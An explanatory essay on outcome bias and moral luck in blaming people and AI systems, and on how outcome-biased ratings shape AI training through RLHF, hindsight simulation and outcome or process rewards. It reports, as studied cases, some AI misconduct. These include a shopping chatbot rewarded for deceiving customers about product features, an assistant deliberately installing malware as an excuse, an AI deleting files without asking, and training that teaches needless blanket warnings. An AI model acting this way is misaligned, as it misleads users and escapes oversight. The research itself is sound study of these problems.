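Outside experiments, people usually see only one outcome. Kneer and Machery gave another 566 people one version of the bath story each and asked about the risk. On average, those who read that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59%, while those who read that he was safe put it at 47%. The people who read about the drowning also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was very likely, but they did not think she had known more about the danger. The drowning seems to have made her look more negligent because it made an accident look more probable.

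Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, examined this question in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main story, Ms Russel houses fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it won't flood this year, so she spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low. In the other, a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

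The deaths increased ratings of Ms Russel's blameworthiness (d = 0.70) and deserved punishment (d = 1.18). Kneer and Skoczeń used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through other measured judgments. Once they accounted for how negligent participants thought she was and whether participants thought she had good reason to expect no flood, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on blame. About two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

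If this is right, most people apply something like the control principle even when their ratings vary with luck. They blame Ms Russel more after the flood because they think she took a greater risk, not because people died. But the analysis is correlational, and as in the drawbridge experiment, some participants may have decided on blame first and then chosen a probability to match.

Another of their experiments tested this more directly by adding an expert who testified that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Participants then gave similar probabilities whether or not the flood occurred, and the flood no longer had a significant effect on perceived negligence. Its effect on blame fell to 0.38 but did not disappear. In a second story, about a man who tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection, stating the risk reduced the effect on blame only from 0.52 to 0.40. Hindsight about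 the risk therefore seems to explain part of the extra blame, but probably not all of it. The rest could be outcome bias, or a sincere belief that causing harm makes someone more blameworthy. Some participants may also have doubted the expert, since more than half gave a probability above 5%.

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the changes in perceived risk are errors, because about 80% of people who saw both outcomes together gave nearly the same probability for each. This doesn't quite follow, because reading that one farm flooded and an identical farm stayed dry gives someone good reason to assign both the same risk, while someone who reads only about the flood may have reason to raise her estimate, as Hedden argued. Nobes and colleagues (2023) also found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, and they discuss both hindsight bias and more rational updating as explanations.

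Their results for punishment resemble Nagel's rough formula. People usually assigned severe punishment only when the outcome was bad and they also thought the person had been negligent. *They should have known better* reports the same pattern for a driver.

### Calculating blame without the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame mathematically, partly so that AI systems can assess responsibility. Their definition compares an action a with each alternative b that the person could have chosen:

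δ = max(0, probability of the harm after a − probability of the harm after b)

blameworthiness of a relative to b = δ × (N − extra cost of b) ÷ N

The extra cost is how much more b would have cost the person than a, including any effort, danger or distress. It counts as zero if b was no more costly. This is why we don't usually blame someone for failing to save another person's life when doing so would have meant losing his own. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost count for less. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

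Suppose that driving for a year with unchecked brakes carries a 3% chance of hitting someone. With N set at 100 and invented costs, the calculation for each driver is:

| Alternative | Chance of hitting someone | δ | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the brakes checked | 1% | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 × 90 ÷ 100 = 0.018 |
| Give up driving | 0% | 0.03 | 50 | 0.03 × 50 ÷ 100 = 0.015 |

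Both drivers have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.018 for hitting someone. Giving up driving would have prevented more harm, but failing to have the brakes checked is more blameworthy because a check was so much easier. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a child actually ran into the road.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate part of moral responsibility. Only the unlucky driver caused a death, so only he can be responsible for one. Their account resembles Zimmerman's distinction between scope and degree, and shows that the position can be stated consistently, but not that it is correct. Someone who accepts moral luck could write an equally consistent definition that multiplies the degree of blame by the harm that occurred.

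Blameworthiness can be calculated from the probabilities a person should have believed instead of the ones he did believe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say this is more reasonable for a driver who has been drinking and thinks he is perfectly safe, or for a doctor who is unaware of a drug's dangers because he never read the warnings. Someone has to estimate those probabilities, usually after the harm has occurred. If the child's death leads a reviewer to put the risk of driving with unchecked brakes at 8% instead of 3%, the unlucky driver's blameworthiness rises from 0.018 to 0.07 × 90 ÷ 100 = 0.063. The reviewer would then judge him three and a half times as blameworthy as the other driver, although the definition takes no account of the outcome.

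## Do people blame AI systems for bad luck as they blame people?

People tend to blame a person more for taking a risk if it ends in harm. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people treat an AI system the same way, and found signs that they blame it less if the risk ends in harm.

In the researchers' story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. If the season is dry, the fertiliser stays concentrated and many people nearby become seriously ill. If it is wet, rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody's health suffers.

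The three agents, two states of knowledge and two outcomes made 12 versions. The 513 people in the analysis, all in the United States, each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much blame Jarvis deserved. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected their ratings far more than anything else, for all three agents. When Jarvis didn't know, participants blamed the employee and the firm more if people fell ill. But they blamed the robot less if people fell ill than if the rain prevented it. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect.

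The evidence for a reversal is thin. Stuart and Kneer show the average ratings only in charts, but with about 43 people per version, their p-values (0.047 when the robot knew and 0.078 when it didn't) imply differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Estimates from groups this small are imprecise, so either difference could be close to zero. They also had not predicted the effect. They have better evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for the three agents (p < 0.001), but that could be true even if the outcome didn't affect how much people blamed the robot.

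### Why might harm reduce blame?

Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is based on responsibility gaps, cases where an AI system causes harm but nobody can properly be held responsible. When people have fallen ill, participants may look for a human who is really to blame, so they hold back from blaming the robot. When nobody is hurt, they have less need to find a human to blame.

They also suggest that people use blame to change behaviour. After a near-disaster, people may want the robot to act more carefully, but after real harm they may prefer to blame the humans behind it. Or people may want to make an example of someone, and switching off a guilty robot would not deter other robots.

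The experiment could not test these explanations, because participants rated only Jarvis. If they blamed the farming company or the developer instead of the robot, the ratings would not show it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) gives some reason to doubt that people look for a human to blame instead. It found signs that, after a bad outcome, people judge someone more leniently for delegating a task to an artificial agent than to a human. If people were looking for a human to blame, the person who delegated the task would be an obvious choice.

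### A patient who lives or dies

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Stuart and Kneer's experiment. The closest test is *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which varied the outcome of an AI system's decision but had no human decision maker for comparison. In Study 2, a hospital's AI system classifies a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. After eight hours, she either sees a doctor and receives medication, or has a heart attack and dies. Study 3 added patients with symptoms of kidney failure.

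Participants blamed the AI system more when the patient died. The table shows the approximate size of this effect (d), calculated from the published test statistics.

| Whom participants blamed | Study 2 (406 people) | Study 3 (538 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Its developer | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| The hospital using it | 0.53 | 0.58 |

This is the opposite of what Stuart and Kneer found. However, a dry season gives no information about the robot's decision, whereas a fatal heart attack suggests that the system had classified the patient wrongly. Some of the extra blame may therefore rest on a reasonable inference.

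The ratings also suggest that people can blame a human without excusing the AI. Participants rated the system, the developer and the hospital separately, and a death increased the blame for all three. Participants who justified blaming the AI by citing its own role blamed the developer slightly more than others did.

According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), over 80 randomised experiments show that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* gives this as the reason people judge machines more harshly after accidents. Stuart and Kneer's results don't fit this rule well, since what the robot knew affected people's judgments much more than what happened.

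When a person's decision turns out badly, much of the extra blame seems to come from a belief that they should have foreseen the result. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants rated an AI system's ability to foresee an outcome at 67.9 on average and its human user's at 38.1. If people generally expect AI systems to foresee more, hindsight bias could make a system look more negligent than a person after the same accident. The experiment did not test this because it had only one condition.

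### Why do studies of automated driving disagree?

Some studies find that people blame self-driving cars more than they blame human drivers, and others find the opposite. The results differ mostly because the researchers compared different things.

When people judge separate accidents, one with a machine driving and one with a human, they tend to blame the machine more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found this in simple, novel and complex situations. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues) found it among 2,647 participants when the description left out the details of the accident.

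The result changes when a human and a machine share control of a car. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake, and blamed a machine about as much as a human. In other stories, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the machine less than the human.

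Participants blamed the machine less because they could also blame a human. A fully autonomous car that failed to avoid the pedestrian received an average rating of 75.6. The average was 59.5 for a machine that made the same mistake while it was the main driver and a human was the second driver. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so a belief that machines are worse drivers doesn't explain the drop. These ratings combine the car with its manufacturer, and blame with causal responsibility, so they don't measure how much people blamed the software alone.

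Someone can therefore hold a machine to a higher standard than a human driver and still blame it less when both make mistakes. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed humans and machines equally when only one driver made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed machines more. Differences between the situations they described may explain this remaining disagreement.

The pedestrian died in every accident that Awad and colleagues described, so these comparisons don't show how luck affects blame. Hong had 248 participants read about crashes in which the victim survived or died. According to the summary by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) in *The AI Double Standard*, participants consistently blamed the self-driving car more than the human driver, and a more severe accident increased the blame. Together with the hospital experiments, this makes it more likely that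 bad outcomes usually increase blame for AI systems, as they do for people. Stuart and Kneer's result may be due to chance or to features of their story that nobody has yet isolated.

### Where does the AI's share of the blame go?

An American court cannot find an AI system legally at fault, so jurors who blame one have to assign its share to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 199 mock jurors to study how jurors might reassign that blame. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI.

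Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted files without asking anyone. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two stories where the company had also helped cause the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again. One juror had first given 10% to the author of the leaked manuscript, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, this juror gave 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share would have risen to 55% if the juror had added the AI's share to it.

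In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. Some of this is expected, because dividing the AI's share in proportion to the existing shares raises all of them. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where this calculation was possible, the victim or the user received clearly more than a proportional share. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the company should answer for everything its system does. Nguyen and colleagues assume that it should for the sake of illustration, but they don't fully endorse this view.

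All four stories ended in harm, so the experiment cannot show whether people blame an AI for bad luck. But it casts doubt on the idea that when people stop blaming an AI, they reliably blame the company behind it instead.

### Judging other AI systems by one

Blame for one AI system can also affect how people see other AI systems. Manoli and colleagues told participants about an office assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work. In another version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

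In the first study, with about 720 participants, misconduct by one chatbot raised the average rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93. Misconduct by a human assistant raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and this increase was not significantly smaller. The second study, with 684 participants, used ratings of all AIs and all humans. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans rose only from 4.05 to 4.15.

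Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and conclude that people judged AIs more harshly as a group. People did generalise more readily from one AI than from one human, but even after an AI's misconduct they expected less immoral behaviour from AIs than from humans. The studies also cannot separate the effect of bad luck from that of bad conduct, because the assistant that caused damage had acted deliberately. Some generalising is reasonable, since copies of the same AI model are likely to share a fault in a way that two human assistants are not, but this does not justify distrusting a system that another company built differently.

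### What is the verdict for?

After an AI system causes harm, people may ask whether the system deserves blame, whether its developer or user should be held responsible, or whether someone should correct or withdraw the system. The outcome matters more for some of these questions than for others.

Lima and colleagues describe arguments that a machine cannot deserve blame because it lacks moral understanding and cannot feel anything. If these arguments are right, no outcome could make an AI system blameworthy. Some of their participants agreed and gave the AI almost no blame. Once the analysis accounted for how participants had justified their answers, harm no longer had a clear effect on blame for the AI. If a system could deserve blame, the puzzle about the two drivers who hadn't checked their brakes would apply to it too.

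Another view is that blame has a social purpose even if its target lacks these qualities. Its value then depends on its effects, and an inverse outcome effect would make blame a poor way to teach. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot learning from such blame might come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harming people.

The outcome affects whether developers and users owe compensation. Under American negligence law, a victim generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused damage. The people who fell ill in the dry season have a loss to claim for, unlike their neighbours in the rainy season. But a company that carelessly let a robot use the fertiliser was equally careless in both seasons.

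Other legal rules depend less on whether someone was careless. The European Union, for example, applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the company that deployed it would be liable for the system's share of the fault, as employers already are for their staff, and the victim would not have to bear that share.

The extra blame that participants gave the hospital in the experiments by Lima and colleagues is therefore ambiguous. It is reasonable if they meant that the hospital owed more after a death, but not if they meant that adopting the system had been a worse decision. Participants also rated how much of a duty the hospital, the developer and the AI each had to make sure the decision was correct. In Study 2, the patient's death had no clear overall effect on these ratings, so participants did not simply judge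 everything more severely.

Whether to correct or withdraw a system depends on what it is likely to do next. A robot that used the fertiliser in a rainy year would probably use it in a dry one, so it needs the same correction whatever the weather. If its program ran on 100 similar farms and one season in five was dry, an average of 20 farms a year would pollute the groundwater badly. Waiting for someone to fall ill before changing the program would gain nothing, because the weather is not evidence about the program.

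The death in the hospital is better evidence, because it suggests an error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. But one death is weak evidence of how often the system makes such errors. The hospital should check how the system classified other patients, including those who survived, before deciding whether to withdraw it.

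## What happens when AI systems are trained on ratings given after the result is known?

When developers train an AI system on people's judgments, any bias in those judgments can change how the system behaves.

Many chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model usually assumes that:

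probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons.

Raters usually choose between a chatbot's answers before they know the consequences of either one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on these choices rewards a chatbot for making people expect good results, whether or not those results follow. For example, a shop's chatbot can get a better rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks, because the customer finds out only after buying it. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated result before they judge the conversation.

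### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of how much a user will benefit from a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit expected on the basis of what the user believes afterwards. The hindsight value is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world that has not seen the conversation. In simplified symbols:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

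hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

Here s is the state of the world (such as whether a television has 8K resolution), z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U is how well things turn out for her. The chatbot can influence her beliefs b, but not the world model's probabilities P. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot convinces her that a television is 95% likely to be suitable, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives it a 0% probability of being suitable, the hindsight value is −1.

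Liang and colleagues also prove that, as a simulation covers a longer period, a rater's choices approach those she would make after seeing all the consequences. The proof assumes that raters judge results by their true value, apart from random error, so it doesn't cover raters who exaggerate losses.

### The shopping experiments

In the main experiment, a customer chose between three versions of a product, such as a television, or bought nothing. The customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

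Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as chatbots. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, rated the conversations and simulated the results. When Llama 2 was trained on immediate ratings with one common method, it learned to please the simulated customers while serving them badly. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, given after the simulated result was known, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when Llama 2 simulated the results itself, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate for this task.

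They then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, who each shopped with one of the chatbots in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
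| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally satisfied at first, but those who used the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings made much better purchases. This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with bad advice when they first receive it. However, the chatbots' replies were written in advance for only ten scenarios, so the study covers fewer conversations than readers might expect from its 200 participants.

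The study tested the finished chatbots on people, but all the ratings used in training came from a language model. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and they matched every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. Liang and colleagues also do not report telling these people how their purchases turned out, so the check is weak evidence that the model reacts to results as people do.

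A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings can still leave out useful information. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two options had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have found that it met the requirement, but would not have learned about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to giving raters only partial hindsight, which does not cover the products they did not buy.

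Luck also played little part in the shopping task. The chatbot's product list usually stated whether an option met the requirement, so the result showed whether the chatbot had told the truth. This is actor information, which is a good reason to change a rating, unlike bad luck after sound advice, as with the washing machine that happened to break.

### Does luck average out?

A simple model shows what outcome bias could do to ratings in such cases:

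rating = q(a) + b × o

Here q(a) is the rater's opinion of action a given what the system could have known, o is the value of the result, and b is the weight the rater gives the result. If q(a) already reflects everything relevant, any positive b is outcome bias. The model and the calculations below are illustrations, not measurements of how people rate AI systems.

Over many cases, good and bad luck cancel out, and the average rating approaches q(a) plus b times the expected value of the result. If the action with the higher q also has the better expected result, it receives the higher average rating however large b is. Biased raters can therefore still teach a system to choose the better action.

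When one action has the higher q and another has the better expected result, the weight b determines which gets the higher average rating. This weight would bias a well-informed rater, but it can help correct the ratings of someone who has been misled. Suppose a misled rater gives a false claim a q of 0.9 and honest advice a q of 0.5, but their expected results are −1 and 0.5. Honest advice gets the higher average rating if b is above about 0.27.

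Even when luck averages out, it can make training less efficient. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, a system attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) gives an example in which all eight attempts are correct but the grader wrongly fails one. That attempt gets a training signal of −2.47, while the others get +0.35. If the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct attempts, 57% of all-correct groups of eight will contain at least one attempt wrongly marked as a failure.

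Sakib tried giving all the attempts in a group the same luck, such as by making the same software tools fail. In a small model, this raised final success by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three pairs of training runs, but it missed the main target registered in advance. There was no clear benefit for random grading errors, so making comparisons fairer doesn't necessarily make a system learn faster.

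Another approach is to judge each result against a standard that accounts for luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Basic training methods would reinforce everything Alice did. If they compared the win with what a team with Megan would normally achieve, Alice would get little credit.

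Errors that always point the same way are harder to remove than random ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites research in which random errors in up to 15% of rewards did little harm to training. But a software test that accepts an incorrect program will accept it every time, so more attempts do not cancel the error. A rater who always exaggerates losses introduces a similar repeated error, while luck affects ratings much like the random errors in that research.

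### Three ways to teach the wrong lesson

Suppose an AI system can choose between a safe action that always gains 0.3 and a risky action that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses 20. The risky action is better because its expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79.

A rater who exaggerates the loss can reverse this ranking. If she scores only results and treats the loss as 100, the risky action averages 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, so the system would learn to choose the safe action and become too cautious. Any score for the loss above 69 would reverse the ranking. A rater who also gives the action its correct q of 0.79 would reverse it only if b were above about 1.6.

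Ratings can also make a system reckless. If the true loss is 200, the risky action has an expected value of 0.99 − 2.00 = −1.01, so the system should avoid it. But about 82% (0.99²⁰) of batches of 20 cases contain no loss, and in those batches the risky action looks better than the safe one. Developers would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss. Simulation can easily produce that many cases, but it helps only if the simulator includes the rare loss.

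Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if raters only choose the better of two results. In 99% of pairs, the risky action gains 1 and beats the safe action's 0.3. The raters' choices don't show how much better one result was, so the risky action wins equally often whether the rare loss is 20 or 200. The employer who paid a bonus whenever one lottery beat another had the same problem. Liang and colleagues also trained their chatbots on comparisons, but no purchase in their task could score below −1.

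A related problem affects systems that learn to copy the actions that came before good results. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates this with a game that offers one certain reward and two gambles that can win or lose. The biggest winners are players who gambled and got lucky, so a system that copies them will learn to gamble, even though its own gambles can still lose.

The third way to teach the wrong lesson is to review only complaints. Suppose the loss is 20 again and people use the system 10,000 times, with 9,900 gains and 100 losses. If everyone who loses complains, along with 1% of those who gain, reviewers see 100 losses and 99 gains. The average result in these cases is (99 − 2,000) ÷ 199, or about −9.6, although the average over all 10,000 uses is 0.79.

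Developers could correct this by counting each reviewed gain 100 times, which gives (9,900 − 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.79, but they would need to know how likely each kind of case was to reach a reviewer. Reviewing a random sample is simpler, provided the sample is large enough to include rare losses.

### Expecting a system to foresee the unforeseeable

Hindsight bias can also change q(a), the rater's opinion of the action. Suppose that after a loss of 20, a rater thinks the system should have estimated the risk at 10% instead of 1%. At that risk, the action would be worth 0.90 − 2.00 = −1.10. The average q over all cases falls only from 0.79 to 0.77 because losses are rare. But among the 199 complaints, it falls to −0.16, below the value of the safe action.

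If the system has no information that distinguishes the cases that go wrong, it can only change what it does in all similar cases. Suppose 1% of cases end in a loss of 20, and a warning would prevent a quarter of these losses but takes time worth 0.1 to each user. The warning's average benefit is 0.01 × ¼ × 20 = 0.05, so it is not worth giving. But if a rater takes off 30 points after every loss because there was no warning, the average penalty for not warning is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, and training will favour warning everyone.

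The demand is reasonable if the system could have obtained the missing information, for instance by asking the user. Developers could tell these cases from the rest by having reviewers judge them without knowing the outcome, and could record that judgment as a second score.

Developers could also measure b by showing raters the same answer with different simulated results, chosen at random. If the results differ by 2 points and the average ratings by 1, b is 0.5. This applies Baron and Hershey's experimental design to training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general idea of correcting ratings with a model of how people make them. However, subtracting b × o would also remove useful information if the rater had been misled about the action.

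### How do people react to results?

Nobody seems to have measured b for people whose ratings train an AI system. When people in the shopping study learned the result, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point. But they also learned from the result that the chatbot had given them bad information, so the drop is not a measure of outcome bias.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who saw results became more willing overall to follow an AI adviser, but after its advice had made their own prediction worse, they relied on it less the next time. That reaction may have been partly reasonable, since a bad prediction is some evidence about the adviser's accuracy.

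Teaching evaluations have a similar problem. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) quotes earlier research suggesting that teachers can often double their odds of a high rating by awarding As instead of Bs or Cs. It proposes correcting the ratings using the grades, which the university already knows. Developers who show raters a simulated result also know that result, so they could try a similar correction.

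Research on AI training often leaves out human raters. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on anyone but the methods' authors.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward scores the steps that led to it. Outcome rewards can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that chose the right answer to a question about magnets after mistaking two south poles facing each other for a north and a south pole.

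Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, explain why outcome rewards can still favour sound reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely to produce a right answer, it will earn more reward on average. As an invented example, suppose a model answers a question 1,000 times:

| Reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
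|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Unsound | 120 | 480 | 600 |

With GRPO, each right answer gets a training signal of about +1.04 and each wrong one about −0.96. Answers based on sound reasoning average +0.84 and those based on unsound reasoning average −0.56, so training favours sound reasoning. But a quarter of the rewarded answers rest on unsound reasoning.

Wen and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter mathematics model. They gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The model trained on final answers did better than the original model for every number of attempts. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

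The advantage disappears when a model can get the answer without using its stated reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. After training, the written reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 tasks, and in 17 it was less useful to another model working out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Adding rewards for the two measures improved both without reducing accuracy.

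Bad reasoning leads to right answers more often in some tasks than in others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that this was very rare in mathematics problems but common when models chose the better of two responses, where a guess is right half the time. It can be more common in harder mathematics. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people judged more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

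Process rewards address this problem directly, but someone has to decide what counts as a good step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that they are harder to collect and, if badly designed, easier to exploit. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many designs tried on logic and algebra problems worked.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward using a very small model and school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model's final answers were right on 1,319 questions and how often its reasoning was valid on 45 of them.

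| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it improved reasoning. Calculations earned points for matching those in a model solution, so a muddled argument could still earn points if its arithmetic was correct. With only 45 questions, the differences in valid reasoning are uncertain, but they suggest that combining the two rewards may work better than rewarding steps alone.

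Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, trained a model to predict these scores, and used it to reward another model for writing good proofs. Like the systems it was meant to improve, the scoring model could reach the right result through bad reasoning. It could give a bad proof the right score while citing errors that did not exist, so they trained another model to check its criticisms. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. This shows that rewarding sound proofs can work, but expert scoring is expensive.

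Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the cost of having people label each step of a solution. Their model marks each step as right or wrong and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives a reward only for a correct prediction, but marking the steps correctly usually helps it predict correctly. The method can still go wrong when a bad solution reaches the right answer by luck. In the magnet question, a model that spotted the mistake and therefore predicted that the final answer was wrong would receive no reward.

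## Do language models that judge decisions show the same biases?

Language models now do some of the judging that people used to do. In the shopping experiments, one model rated another's conversations, and several studies of mathematical reasoning used a model to check whether the reasoning was sound. Models also judge their own work. Some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools) write a lesson after each run and read it before later ones. If models judge by results as people do, systems trained on their ratings could learn the same bias, and agents could keep following a lesson they drew from one unlucky result.

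### Larger effects than in people

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, took eight experiments that psychologists had run on people and repeated them on four language models from 2023. One experiment, from Kneer and Skoczeń's work on moral luck, involved someone taking a risk that either did or didn't end in harm. Each model estimated the risk before learning the outcome. It then judged how probable the harm had been, whether the person had good reason to expect no harm, how reckless, negligent and blameworthy the person was, and how much punishment they deserved.

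Among people, the largest effect of the outcome on any of these six judgments was d = 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro showed clear effects only on the two questions about probability, but it gave just 28 valid responses out of 100.

The models weren't necessarily up to seven times as biased as people, because their answers varied only about half as much, which makes d larger for the same difference. This difference in variation alone would turn a d of 0.83 into about 1.5, which could explain the smallest of the models' effects but not the largest. A hundred answers from one model are also more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people answering once.

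When people see both outcomes together, most of these effects shrink, but the models' responses varied. GPT-4 put the probability of harm at 50% for both outcomes in all 99 valid responses, but still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad one. Hindsight bias about the risk can't explain that difference. It could be outcome bias, or GPT-4 may have learned the common view that causing harm deserves more blame. Claude 2.1 also gave similar probabilities for both outcomes, but the effects on blame and punishment were even larger than when it was shown only one. Nearly all the effects grew for Llama 2.

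*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) examines how language models judge medical cases. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the models' judgments shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. As with the later X-ray in the tumour case, using the later part of the timeline is an error only if the question is what a physician could have known at the time.

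### A lesson from bad luck

Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether the lesson an agent draws from an unlucky result can affect its next decision. It used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. For each task, the agent had two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

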